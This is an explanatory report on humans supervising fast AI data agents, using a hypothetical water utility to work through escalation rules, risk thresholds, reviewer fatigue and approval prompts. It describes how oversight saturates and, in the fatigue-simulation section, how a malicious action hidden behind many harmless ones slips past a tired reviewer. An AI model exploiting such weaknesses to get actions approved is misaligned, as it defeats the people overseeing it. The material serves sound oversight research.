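# Human supervision of fast AI systems in everyday infrastructure

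## What supervisors of fast AI systems do

People who supervise an AI system decide what it may do, watch what it does, check its results, and stop it or undo its actions when it goes wrong. This kind of supervision used to be mainly a concern in factories and cockpits. It now also matters for the databases behind water bills and hospital registers, because AI systems have begun to change stored records and settings themselves, whereas earlier systems only made suggestions to a clerk or an engineer.

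A system of this kind is an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, such as database commands, as well as producing text. Most agents run on a large language model, a program that has been trained on vast amounts of text and can read and write prose and code. The supervisor is the person responsible for what the agent does while it works. A supervisor who judges items one at a time, such as individual address changes, is called a reviewer. Most of the practical problems arise because the agent works faster than the reviewer.

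### What an agent does with records and databases

An agent that tunes a database changes settings such as how much memory the database reserves or how many connections it accepts, reads the resulting performance figures, and adjusts again. An agent that diagnoses faults gathers evidence from the running system. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, D-Bot, in which a chief agent coordinates several specialised agents, each with its own knowledge from technical documents. Together they search through a tree of possible causes. The remedy may be as simple as restarting a failed service.

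The other large part of the work is data repair, which means changing stored records to correct errors, fill gaps or remove contradictions. An agent may infer a missing postcode from the street and town, or rewrite dates so that they share one format. It may also judge whether two records describe the same person, which is called entity resolution. IterClean alternates between repairing and detecting errors, and starts another round if any remain after a repair. For entity resolution, COMEM uses a mid-sized language model to screen candidate pairs before a stronger model selects the matches.

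The standard test sets show what errors in the data look like. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) describes a table of US hospitals with 509 wrong cells, each with an x in place of one character, and a table of craft beers in which the state is appended to the name of the city. These errors are easy to spot. A third table, of films, is harder because many of its wrong cells hold the value that a different website gives for the same film, so both values look reasonable.

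A wrong value that looks reasonable can become a silent error, one that passes the available checks and gives no visible sign. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, explain why data work produces such errors. A task can finish without raising an exception and deliver a plausible result that rests on a false assumption. Even when something does fail openly, the error message often shows only a late symptom and gives little information about the step that caused it. Errors also affect later steps. Zhu and colleagues trace how a misread table layout leads to a wrong query, then to badly prepared data, a misleading analysis and finally a bad decision. A supervisor who waits for an alarm may therefore not learn of an error for a long time.

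*Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), a survey of data preparation with language models, concludes that current cleaning agents lack effective safeguards against accumulating errors and against corrections the model has made up. *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (2026) compared several designs on data with artificially planted errors. The baseline, which relied on fixed profiling rules, scored highest on a detection measure that balances errors found against false flags. No design was best on detection, repair, safety and cost together. Fixed rules may catch planted errors more easily than real ones, so the result does not show that language models are worse at detection in general, but it does mean that a utility cannot assume its most sophisticated component will detect errors best.

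### How much autonomy data agents have

Vendors and researchers use the term "data agent" for both a chatbot that drafts a query and a system that reorganises a whole data store. Zhu and colleagues worry that this leads users to trust the wrong one and leaves it unclear who is liable when it fails. They propose a classification modelled on SAE J3016, the car industry standard that grades driving automation in six levels. They classify a data agent by who designs the pipeline (the steps from raw data to result) and who carries it out.

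| Level | Who designs the steps | Who carries them out | The person's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, no autonomy | Person | Person | Everything |
| L1, assistance | Person | Person, with answers or code from the agent | Runs and verifies each suggestion |
| L2, partial autonomy | Person | Agent, inside the person's pipeline | Manages the pipeline as a whole |
| L3, conditional autonomy | Agent | Agent | Supervises, reviewing plans and outcomes |
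| L4, high autonomy | Agent, which also finds the tasks | Agent | Receives the results |
| L5, full autonomy | Agent, which also invents new methods | Agent | None |

Suppose a company wants to find customers with two accounts. At L1, the model writes the query and a clerk runs it. At L2, the agent runs the query, reads the result and corrects its own code, but an engineer has already set the stages of the pipeline. An L3 agent would need only the goal, and would both design and execute the pipeline while a person supervised. In the survey's notation, the person's role at L3 is Supervise(π, ε), where π is designing the pipeline and ε is executing it.

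By this measure, most working systems are still at L2. Zhu and colleagues found none that had fully reached L3, only a group they call "Proto-L3", which includes commercial products such as Snowflake's Cortex and Google's BigQuery. Most of these systems plan some of their own steps, but only from a fixed set of operations. When a step fails, they tend to patch the symptom and can get stuck in a loop. The people who design and run them remain accountable. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) place systems at the same levels in *Data Agents*, a tutorial for the database conference SIGMOD, and call fully realised L4 and L5 agents "speculative". The tutorial shares its authors with the survey, so it updates their assessment more than it independently confirms it.

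The placement may hold up even as language models improve quickly. Zhou and colleagues argue that an agent with perfect tools and perfect reasoning can still be silently wrong because it lacks a disciplined routine for checking its steps. One of the gaps they list for September 2026 is that agents do not ask for clarification when they should.

Writers on the subject, including enthusiasts for automation, are fairly consistent about which tasks remain for people. Agarwal, Amini and colleagues (2025) at IBM Research argue for near-complete automation in *Can AI Autonomously Build, Operate, and Use the Entire Data Stack?* In their proposed system, people still clarify the goal, approve actions that change the system's state, and receive the results. They add that people often need to validate changes to data, database layouts and frequently used scripts, because one mistake there spreads. They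 also expect trouble with quality rules specific to one industry, because a model's training rarely covers them. One such rule is that two customers in the same house can have the same name.

One of the performance measures suggested in the IBM proposal is the percentage of tasks completed without human input, so every approval lowers the score. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) argues instead that low autonomy in high-stakes work is often a deliberate choice, and that regulation such as the EU AI Act reserves some decisions for people anyway.

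Firms seem to lean towards caution for now. In a Dynatrace survey of large enterprises, cited in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), humans verified 69% of agents' decisions, and about half of the projects were still at the pilot stage or earlier. Dynatrace sells monitoring software, and the figure doesn't show how closely people checked the decisions. Safeguards within the products are less consistent. According to another survey, cited in *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), developers release the great majority of data agents without explicit trust or safety mechanisms.

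### In the loop and on the loop

Supervision takes two basic forms. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can step in. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, describes a human in the loop as a reviewer whom each output must pass, and a human on the loop as a supervisor who watches behaviour in the aggregate.

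An agent's autonomy level does not determine which form of supervision applies. An L2 agent that follows a rigid pipeline can write thousands of changes an hour without anyone approving them, while a far more capable agent can wait for approval at every step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats autonomy as an organisation's choice for each class of task, made by weighing the expected harm against the cost of review. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) bases its scale entirely on the person's role, which runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An approver is in the loop only for consequential actions, while an observer is on the loop, with activity logs and an emergency off switch.

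In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly everyone described the human in the loop as the current default, and many expected a move to a looser form of supervision. One participant, speaking of the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and then, as confidence grew, to "incrementally release the human". The practical reason for such a move, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), is that people cannot approve each action as agents carry out longer chains of them. The paper recommends approval at chosen points, monitoring and review in batches, with looser requirements only for agents that have demonstrated their reliability.

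This kind of work has a longer history under the name "supervisory control". Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Nimmo and Cochran (1997), in *Future of Supervisory Systems in Process Industries*, date it in process plants to the early 1970s, when the first control computers had very little memory and a primitive interface. Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, gave examples from chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, urban transit and the monitoring of hospital patients. They stressed how much a single decision could affect and how much information an operator had to absorb quickly. Bainbridge (1983) observed that a more advanced control system may make the human contribution more crucial. Graded scales of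 automation also come from this field. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea vehicles.

The clearest example of a move from one form of supervision to the other is in aviation. The U.S. Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) predicted that aircraft would react within microseconds or less and that people would increasingly be on the loop, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions" (quoted in Computerwoche's *U.S. Air Force foretells drone that can make attack decisions*). In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, an Air Force colonel said that one pilot would take charge of a fleet of small drones instead of flying a single aircraft, and that a person would still decide on strikes.

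The parallel between plants and databases is limited because a plant operator has gauges and can see when a tank overfills, whereas a customer table with a wrong merge looks like any other.

### An invented example: the water utility

In a hypothetical example, a utility's AI agent works through customer and meter records and proposes 40,000 repairs a day, or roughly one every two seconds around the clock. One in 1,000 is wrong, or 40 a day. Four reviewers each have six hours of review time a day and spend 30 seconds on a repair. Each can judge 720 a day, and together they can judge 2,880, or 7.2% of the total. Reviewing every repair at that pace would take about 333 hours a day, the work of 56 reviewers.

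Most of the proposals are like the one for meter 20817, which appears twice in the meter table, once with a stray space after the number. Both rows have the same address, installation date and last reading. The agent proposes to delete the second row and attach its history to the first. A reviewer can see in a few seconds that the repair is sound.

For example, a father and son both have accounts in the name of Robert Hale at 14 Mill Lane, where the son lives in an annexe with its own meter. The agent proposes to merge the accounts as duplicates and keep the more recent telephone number, which is the son's. Every field of the merged account would be valid, and the database would accept the change. The evidence against the merge, two active meters and two dates of birth, is in other tables, which a reviewer with 30 seconds may well not open. After the merge, the father would receive the bill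 for both households. Warnings of a planned shut-off would go to the son's telephone and not to the father, who needs water for his home dialysis machine.

### The supervisor's tasks

In an essay on the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) website, Sheridan divided supervision into functions that include planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing and intervening. For an agent that repairs records, supervision begins before the agent runs, when someone decides which actions need a person. The utility might let the agent delete duplicate meter rows by itself but require it to pass every merger of two customer records to a reviewer. Passing an action to a person is called escalation.

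The reviewer answers approval prompts, which are requests to allow or refuse one proposed action before it runs. Someone also has to watch the system as it carries out actions that do not need approval. After a long spell of good behaviour, supervisors can be tempted to check less than the real error rate warrants, a habit known as automation complacency. Finished repairs need checking too, either all of them or a sample. Two figures measure how well any of these checks works: the catch rate, which is the share of wrong or dangerous actions it detects, and the number of false alarms, which are objections to sound actions.

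Since four people cannot read 40,000 repairs, the utility will want a checker, which is software, often an AI model itself, that judges the agent's actions before or after they run. The utility also needs a way to stop the agent and undo its changes. For the Hales, that means splitting the account again and finding every bill and message that was misdirected in the meantime. Someone also has to keep the reviewers competent and measure what they catch, in some settings because the law requires effective oversight. One method is to plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real work and count how many the reviewers flag.

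## Deciding which actions need a person

The utility's four reviewers can read 2,880 of the 40,000 repairs that the agent proposes each day, or 7.2%. (As before, every figure for the utility is invented.) If they picked those 2,880 at random, they would see about three of the day's 40 wrong repairs, and would still have to recognise them as wrong. If they split their 24 hours of review time equally among all the repairs, they would have about two seconds for each. Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while, because the utility can double the agent's output by running a second copy. Whoever chooses which repairs the reviewers see therefore limits how many wrong ones they can catch, however careful they are.

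### What a queue does to review time

The daily total hides a problem of timing. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on an item clears 120 an hour, so a supply of 114 an hour looks manageable. In the simplest queue model there is one reviewer, items arrive at random moments, and review times vary at random around their average. If λ is the average number of arrivals per hour and μ the number the reviewer can clear, then an item spends on average

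W = 1 / (μ − λ)

hours in the system, counting both the wait and the review. At 96 arrivals an hour, that comes to 1/24 of an hour, or 2.5 minutes. At 114 it comes to 1/6 of an hour, or 10 minutes. Arrivals have risen by less than a fifth and the delay has quadrupled. The average number of items waiting or under review, which is λ times W, goes from 4 to 19. At 120 arrivals an hour the queue has no stable length and keeps growing. The reason is that a reviewer cannot store idle time: a quiet quarter of an hour at ten o'clock does nothing for the rush at eleven.

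An agent that works in batches creates larger rushes than those in the model. Suppose that after an import of new meter readings it sends one reviewer 240 items in an hour, and 120 remain at the end of that hour. If arrivals then return to 96 an hour, the backlog shrinks by 24 an hour and takes five hours to clear. If they return to 114, it shrinks by six an hour and takes 20 hours, more than three of the reviewer's six-hour days. A team that wants short delays must therefore plan for less than its theoretical maximum. At 96 items per reviewer per hour, the utility's team handles 2,304 a day instead of 2,880.

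How much a delay matters depends on the record, because the old value stays in place while a repair waits. A stray space in a meter number can remain for a week without hurting anyone, but a wrong telephone number can do harm if the utility is about to send shut-off warnings to it. The length of the queue also affects the people working through it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software built around agents, warns that the quality of review falls when approval requests are too frequent or allow too little time.

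Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, use the term "oversight saturation" for the failure that results when agents act faster and on a larger scale than their overseers can follow. They describe how it erodes scrutiny. Reviewers come to trust the automated output and stop maintaining their own understanding of the task. Repeated requests wear them down until they approve by reflex. Over time, they may lose the knowledge they would need to judge the output at all. Reid and colleagues add that saturation can set in long before any particular failure gets through. At the utility, the log would show a reviewer's name and a time against every approved repair whether or not oversight was saturated.

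### Sorting actions by the damage an error could do

The usual advice is to sort actions by whether they need human review. Reid and colleagues recommend leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and reserving human review for actions that are irreversible, high in impact, external, novel or uncertain, but they report no trial of this approach. *Agent-Native Applications* describes three ways to trigger human review. The application's designers can list actions that always need it, the agent can ask for it when unsure, and the software that coordinates the agents can trigger a review when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting cost.

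For record repair, the designers' list matters most. An agent that proposes to merge the records of the two Robert Hales may well report high confidence, because the names and addresses match. One merger among hundreds is not unusual behaviour either. A reviewer would still see this one if the list required review of every merger of two customer records.

To draw up such a list, the utility can ask whether it can undo each type of action, how many records or people the action affects, how soon harm would follow, and whether an error would show later without anyone looking for it. The answers differ considerably across four invented actions.

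| Action | Can the utility undo it? | Reach | When harm would follow | Would an error show? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one postcode | Yes, if the database keeps the old value | One address | With the next letter | Probably, as returned post | Allow |
| Merge two accounts | Yes, but with more work each week | Two customers and their households | With the next bill or shut-off warning | Often not | Escalate |
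| Delete 6,000 meter rows | Only from a backup | 6,000 meters | From the next billing run | Rarely | Forbid |
| Change a billing rule | The rule yes, the bills already sent no | 90,000 customers | From the next billing run | Only if the error is large | Escalate to the tariff manager |

The agent can correct a single postcode alone, but if it has misread a list of streets, it may make the same wrong correction 5,000 times. A rule applied to each action separately would allow them all, because each correction is small. So the utility also needs a limit on repetition, such as 200 corrections of one pattern a day, beyond which the agent has to submit the pattern to a reviewer. The reviewer can judge a pattern from a dozen examples in a few minutes, and that decision covers more records than the whole team could read in a day.

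The utility can reverse a merger of two accounts, but this gets harder as payments, readings and letters collect on the merged account. After three months, someone has to work out which of them belonged to the father. The database gives no warning in the meantime. A reviewer should check each merger before it is made, with both meters and both dates of birth on the screen, and will need more than 30 seconds to do so.

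In the third case, the agent proposes to delete 6,000 meter rows that have had no reading for two years. Some of them belong to holiday homes. A meter that is missing from the table produces no bill, and customers who get no bill seldom complain. The utility could restore the rows from a backup, but it would have to avoid losing everything its staff had entered since. A reviewer can't check 6,000 rows behind a single approval prompt, so their approval would mean very little. It is better to forbid the deletion and let the agent mark the rows as inactive, which tidies the table almost as well and can be reversed with one command.

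The billing rule is a single row in a settings table, so a filter that counts records would treat a change to it like a change to a postcode, even though it affects every customer at the next billing run. Changing the rule back takes a second but doesn't correct bills already sent, and an overcharge of 1% might go unnoticed for years. The person responsible for tariffs should make this decision, because a record reviewer with a long queue lacks the authority and the time. That person could judge the change from a trial calculation on last month's bills.

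Reviewers spend no time on forbidden actions, because the agent cannot request them. Forbidding an action makes sense when no reviewer could judge it from a prompt and the agent has a safer substitute. Withholding the database permission enforces the ban more firmly than a written instruction to the agent. Allowing an action without review makes sense when the utility can easily reverse it and would learn of an error in time to do so.

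The utility will need to revise the list as it gains experience. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), a study of approval gates for coding agents, suggests using the log of past decisions to learn which actions reviewers always approve and which they always block. Actions they always block are good candidates for prohibition, but constant approval is harder to interpret, because a reviewer who has stopped reading also approves everything. Before the utility moves mergers from "escalate" to "allow" because reviewers have always approved them, it should check whether those reviewers would have noticed a bad one.

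Sorting can help reviewers see more errors in the same 24 hours. Suppose the agent proposes 300 mergers a day and a reviewer needs three minutes for each. Reading them all takes 15 hours, which leaves nine hours for 1,080 other repairs at 30 seconds each. The team now reads 1,380 items, fewer than half as many as before, but if 12 of the day's 40 wrong repairs are mergers, it sees about 13 errors instead of three. This depends on the utility knowing where its errors are. If mergers were wrong no more often than other repairs, the reviewers would see between one and two errors a day, fewer than with a random selection. Sorting might still be worthwhile, because a wrong merger does more harm than a wrong postcode, but the utility could no longer justify it by the number of errors found.

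### Risk scores and the cost of a mistake

Within a class such as mergers, some proposals are far more doubtful than others. A checker can give each one a risk score, for example from 0 to 100, and escalate everything at or above a threshold. Where to put the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which is usually very unequal. A missed error can leave a dialysis patient without water, while a false alarm wastes half a minute of a reviewer's time.

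Turan assigns penalties to the choice between letting a coding agent's action run and escalating it to a person. The penalty is 1 for escalating a safe action, 5 for letting an action run that should have waited for approval, and 50 for letting one run that should never run. Escalating an action of this worst kind also has a penalty of 1, since someone has to read it. If an action is either safe or of the worst kind, and p is the probability that it is the worst kind, then the average penalty is 50p for letting it run and 1 for escalating it. Escalation therefore has the lower average penalty whenever p is above 2%.

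That calculation assumes a reviewer who catches every bad action. With a catch rate of c, the expected loss from escalating is 1 for the reading plus 50p(1 − c) for the errors the reviewer misses. This is lower than the loss from letting the action run only when p is above 1/(50c). A reviewer who catches half of the bad actions therefore raises the threshold from 2% to 4%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a product announcement from the seller of the automated alternative, gives a catch rate of 13.6% for paid testers, which would raise the threshold to about 15%. A weak reviewer is a reason to ask less often, at least if the only other choice is to let the action run. The comparison is different if the agent can refuse the action or wait for a better-informed person.

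In the invented figures for the utility, 12 of 300 mergers (4%) are wrong. If a wrong merger counts as 50 times as bad as an unnecessary question and reviewers catch half of the wrong mergers, review only just breaks even. That weight is a judgement, though. If the utility counts a wrong merger as 1,000 times as bad, because it could misdirect a shut-off warning, the error rate that justifies review falls to 0.2%, and a person should review every merger. Ordinary repairs still don't need review, because their error rate is 0.1% or less and their mistakes do much less harm. Changing the weight can reverse these decisions, while a small change in the error rate would hardly affect them, so a manager should choose the weight, not the checker's developer.

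A risk score of 30 out of 100 can be read as a 30% chance that an action is bad only if someone has checked that about 30% of actions with that score were bad. Turan had a language model score the unclear cases and does not claim that those scores are calibrated. The utility would have to take a few hundred finished mergers from each band of scores, find out which were wrong, and set the threshold from the result.

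Even with perfect counting, people can disagree about which actions a system should ask about. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose and labelled them by hand: 42 safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 to block. Turan deliberately favoured hard cases, including ambiguous actions, such as installing a software package or releasing code to a test server, and deletion commands disguised by encoding. The set also includes harmless commands that look alarming, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages that the computer can fetch again. A language model then labelled the same actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance.

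Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. The cautious and strict reviewers agreed fairly well, at 0.71. The pragmatic reviewer agreed with the cautious one at only 0.42, and considered 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious one accepted 45. The majority of the three matched Turan's own label in 74% of cases. Because the reviewers were simulated, the figure is weak evidence of how much real engineers would disagree, and the choice of personalities probably produced much of the disagreement. It does illustrate that a threshold depends on somebody's tolerance for risk. At the utility, there is a definite answer to whether the two Robert Hales are one person, but whether merging namesakes at one address is risky enough to interrupt a reviewer is a judgment on which two competent managers might differ.

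Turan then tested how well a checker could separate the safe actions from the others. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and the language model Claude Haiku scored the rest. Turan found no useful threshold. A setting that let no dangerous action run without approval also stopped nearly every safe one, and the best policy under the cost table was to escalate almost everything. Turan notes that this result comes from the 50 to 1 ratio, and that a milder ratio would have let more actions through. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet, could safely let a few actions run without approval, a modest improvement. For these actions, which were chosen for their difficulty, the checker still left most decisions to the reviewer, so the outcome depended on how many requests a reviewer can handle well.

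### When escalating more lets more danger through

To study this, Turan built a simulation with a simple account of tiredness. A reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with every further item until it reaches 20%. As a formula, the reliability after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

A dangerous action can get through if the checker lets it run without human review, or if the checker escalates it and a tired reviewer approves it. Escalating more actions makes the first failure less common but the second more common, so the best policy lies somewhere between escalating very few actions and escalating a lot of them.

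| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this simulation, sending the reviewer fewer requests makes the system safer. With a capacity of 25, escalating 64% of the actions lets through 42% of the dangerous ones, while escalating every action lets through 57%.

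Turan assumed the reviewer's fatigue rather than measuring it in people, and the result follows almost directly from the formula. With a capacity of 25, the simulated reviewer's reliability falls to its 20% floor at the 65th item, so when the checker escalates all 125 actions, nearly half are reviewed at that level. If reliability stayed constant, escalating everything would always let through the least danger. Turan is an independent researcher, the set of actions is small, and one person's labels serve as the standard throughout. Turan acknowledges all of this, presents the curve as a modelling result that calls for a study with people, and credits the underlying ideas to earlier work.

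Escalating 64% of actions also isn't a setting to copy. Turan counts an action as dangerous if it needed approval or should never have run, so 83 of the 125 actions, about two in three, are dangerous. At the utility, only one in 1,000 proposed repairs is wrong. A reviewer there would spend nearly all of the time on sound proposals, so a sensible share to escalate is bound to be far lower. The levels of danger in the table are high because the checker performs poorly on hard cases. Real reviewers would let more dangerous actions through, since they make mistakes even when fresh.

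The utility can learn from the model that an unnecessary question uses up attention that a later, more important question will need. An attacker could exploit this. In a further simulation, Turan hid one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. Under a policy that escalated 88% of routine actions, the malicious action got past the tired reviewer 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. Under a policy that escalated 26%, the attack began to succeed only after about 100. Someone trying to push a fraudulent merger through the utility's queue would likewise do best to submit it after many trivial corrections.

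### How quickly reviewers tire

The evidence is mixed on whether real reviewers behave like Turan's. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, but most of the evidence comes from other fields, especially medicine.

Some of the evidence supports a steep decline in accuracy. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Among people who labelled small pictures of things such as cats and lorries, Mou and colleagues also found nine who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy dropped by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. They picked out these nine because of their decline, so the result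 doesn't show how common such declines are.

Similar patterns appear outside medicine. Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel of Harvard studied food safety inspectors and found, as The Counter reported, that the average number of violations an inspector cites falls by 3.2% with each further inspection in a day. Inspectors also cited 5.1% fewer violations when a visit threatened to prolong their shift. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 studies, including one of 605,835 earnings forecasts, which found that financial analysts were less accurate on days when they issued many forecasts. Inspecting kitchens and forecasting earnings differ from reading proposed changes on a screen, so these studies don't establish a rate of decline for people who do that work.

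In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) found no such loss among 360 experts in the English screening programme, who read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women on screen. The work was somewhat like the utility's, with quick decisions and few real problems. The experts took a median of 36 seconds per woman, and screening found cancer in fewer than one woman in 100. Their cancer detection rate did not change over 200 consecutive cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more. Their average time per case fell from about 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th case. Most of the recalls they avoided would have been false alarms, so their overall accuracy improved.

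The workshop and the screening programme gave opposite results on the same measure. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues argue that people who know they are in a study, with no real patient at risk, perform differently from people at their normal work, and that this weakens earlier research on declining attention. The experts in their study also set their own pace and took breaks when they chose. A queue would set the pace for the utility's reviewers, which is one reason not to assume that they would sustain their performance as well.

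The result is also hard to apply to the utility because a falling refusal rate there would be ambiguous. The screening experts grew more reluctant to raise an objection as they went on. In England this led to no detectable drop in the cancers they found. *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, a Norwegian study of about three million screen readings, also found fewer recalls later in a batch, but the modelled share of cancers that a reader detected fell slightly, from 88.7% at the 10th position to 87.7% at the 60th. The researchers doubted that the difference matters clinically. If refusals at the utility fell over the day in the same way, the refusal rate alone would not show whether the reviewers had learnt to ignore harmless oddities or had stopped opening the second table.

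Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, doubt that making many decisions worsens later ones. Many studies had reported such an effect, and the best known found that judges granted parole more often in the morning or after a meal. They argue that most of those researchers searched old records for patterns without first defining fatigue or predicting its effects, which makes it possible to find an effect in almost any data. They therefore registered their predictions before testing them on nurses at a Swedish telephone advice service. They predicted that tired nurses would fall back on their most frequent judgement and would rate cases as more urgent to be on the safe side.

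The first comparison used hours when the morning and afternoon shifts overlapped, so nurses near the end of a shift and nurses who had just started took calls from the same stream of patients. A second compared calls before and after breaks. Neither prediction held, and each main test favoured "no effect" by a factor of more than 22. Andersson and colleagues do not rule out a weaker effect, or one confined to particular settings. They measured the nurses' choices, not their errors, so a nurse could have become less accurate without shifting towards a personal default or greater urgency.

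These studies do not support a general figure for how many items a reviewer can check before becoming unreliable. The drop in Turan's formula, two percentage points per item, is much steeper than any found in the studies of screening in normal practice. The case for sorting does not depend on fatigue, because even a tireless team at the utility could read only a small part of each day's repairs. Any fatigue would further reduce the number the team can read well.

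### Adjusting escalation to the reviewers' load

If reviewers' capacity varies from hour to hour, a fixed threshold will be wrong much of the time. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, analyze this problem for social media, where posts far outnumber reviewers. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month. Platforms commonly set two fixed thresholds on a post's estimated harmfulness. The software removes posts above the upper threshold, keeps those below the lower one, and sends the rest to human reviewers.

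Lykouris and Weng find two faults in this. First, an average can hide a wide spread, so a type of post that is harmless on average may still include a few very harmful ones. The utility's mergers of namesakes at one address would be an example, since most are true duplicates but a few are fathers and sons. A type with a higher average risk but little variation may need a person less. Second, fixed thresholds don't adjust to the queue, so reviewers get more posts than they can handle on busy days and sit idle on quiet days, when they could have looked at posts the software misjudges.

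Their alternative compares two losses for every item. The first is the expected loss if the software decides alone, added up over the time the post stays relevant. The second is the delay that one more item causes for the rest, estimated from the number of similar items already waiting. The system sends the item to a person only if the first loss, after weighting, is greater than the second. When a reviewer becomes free, the next item comes from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how long that type takes to review. Even a slightly doubtful item therefore goes to a person when the queue is empty, but only the worst items do when it is full.

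They prove that their rule works well in the long run. Let ℓ be the longest time for which a post stays relevant. If software alone or people alone make the decisions, the average loss, measured against a benchmark with the same review capacity, grows at least in proportion to ℓ. Under their rule, it grows only with the square root of ℓ. The rule also did better in simulations than rules that ignore the queue. The theory assumes that a reviewer who looks at an item always finds the truth. This is optimistic, because the utility's reviewers could look at the Hales' merger and still approve it.

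Facebook cannot ask its users to post more slowly, so some posts must go unreviewed when its moderation queue is full. The utility, however, can slow its agent down. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, risk tier and period, and having the system add a delay, pause low-priority agents or call in more reviewers once the load exceeds it. For postcodes, the utility could follow Lykouris and Weng and let more corrections through unreviewed on a busy day. For mergers, it should keep requiring review and pause the job that produces them. Otherwise a person would check the Hales' accounts on a quiet day but not on the day after a large import, when the agent may be making more mistakes than usual.

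To know when the limit is near, Reid and colleagues would track the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each item, how often reviewers overrule the agent, the escalation rate, and the share of seeded errors that reviewers detect. The last matters most, because a team can meet every speed target while approving everything. An approval rate of 300 an hour from someone who normally manages 120 should prompt a pause even if the queue is short.

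Some researchers go further and try to make the software account for the reviewer's condition. They work in a field called learning to defer, which trains a system to decide when to answer by itself and when to pass a case to a person. Under the basic rule, the system defers if the person is at least as likely as the system to be right on that case. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) makes the person's chance of being right depend on how many cases they have already handled that day. In one of the paper's curves, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% after a short warm-up and then falls towards 70%. Only cases passed to the person add to their workload, so each request makes later ones less valuable. The system therefore learns to save the person for cases where their review makes the most difference.

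In tests on four sets of images, again with simulated reviewers, Zhang and colleagues' method beat earlier ones that assume a person's performance stays constant. They took the general shape of the curve from psychological research and did not fit it to reviewers at work. Their simulated person also recovers only overnight. If a utility used such a curve for staff who behave like the English screening experts, it would take work away from them just as they were getting faster and no less accurate.

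Mou and colleagues' system adjusts to whether the person's recent answers were right instead of assuming a fixed curve, so it can follow someone who tires in the morning and recovers after lunch. They tested it on image classification with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the records of real annotators, and it made better choices than a system that ignored time. But it needs to know which recent answers were right. Unlike a test set, customer records often don't include the correct answer, and a wrong merger that a reviewer approved this morning may come to light next year or never. The utility could partly fill this gap with seeded errors, whose right answers it knows, but these would also take up review time. If one in every 50 items were seeded, a reviewer who reads 720 a day would see about 14, which is too few to tell whether their accuracy had dropped that afternoon or they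 had made a few mistakes by chance.

The same lack of feedback affects the checker that does the sorting. Lykouris and Weng point out that people label only the items the system sends them, so the system can keep misjudging a type of item it never sends. They propose a separate queue for items whose labels would improve the system most. Reviewers take from this queue first, but it holds only one item at a time so that it does not use up their hours. At the utility, reviewers would occasionally see a postcode correction that the rules would have let through. Without such reviews, the utility could not learn that its list of allowed actions included a dangerous type of repair.

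## Approving actions one at a time

The utility's rules require a reviewer's approval for the merger of the two Robert Hales. The software around the agent holds back the agent's command while a reviewer reads a description of it and approves or refuses. The software then either runs the command or notifies the agent that the reviewer refused. How much protection this gives depends on what the descriptions contain and whether the reviewer still reads them after the first few dozen.

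### What a prompt shows and what it leaves out

Most of the research concerns coding agents. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code requests approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of the field, most approval prompts in commercial products consist of a raw command on a single line, and some show only "Allow this action?"

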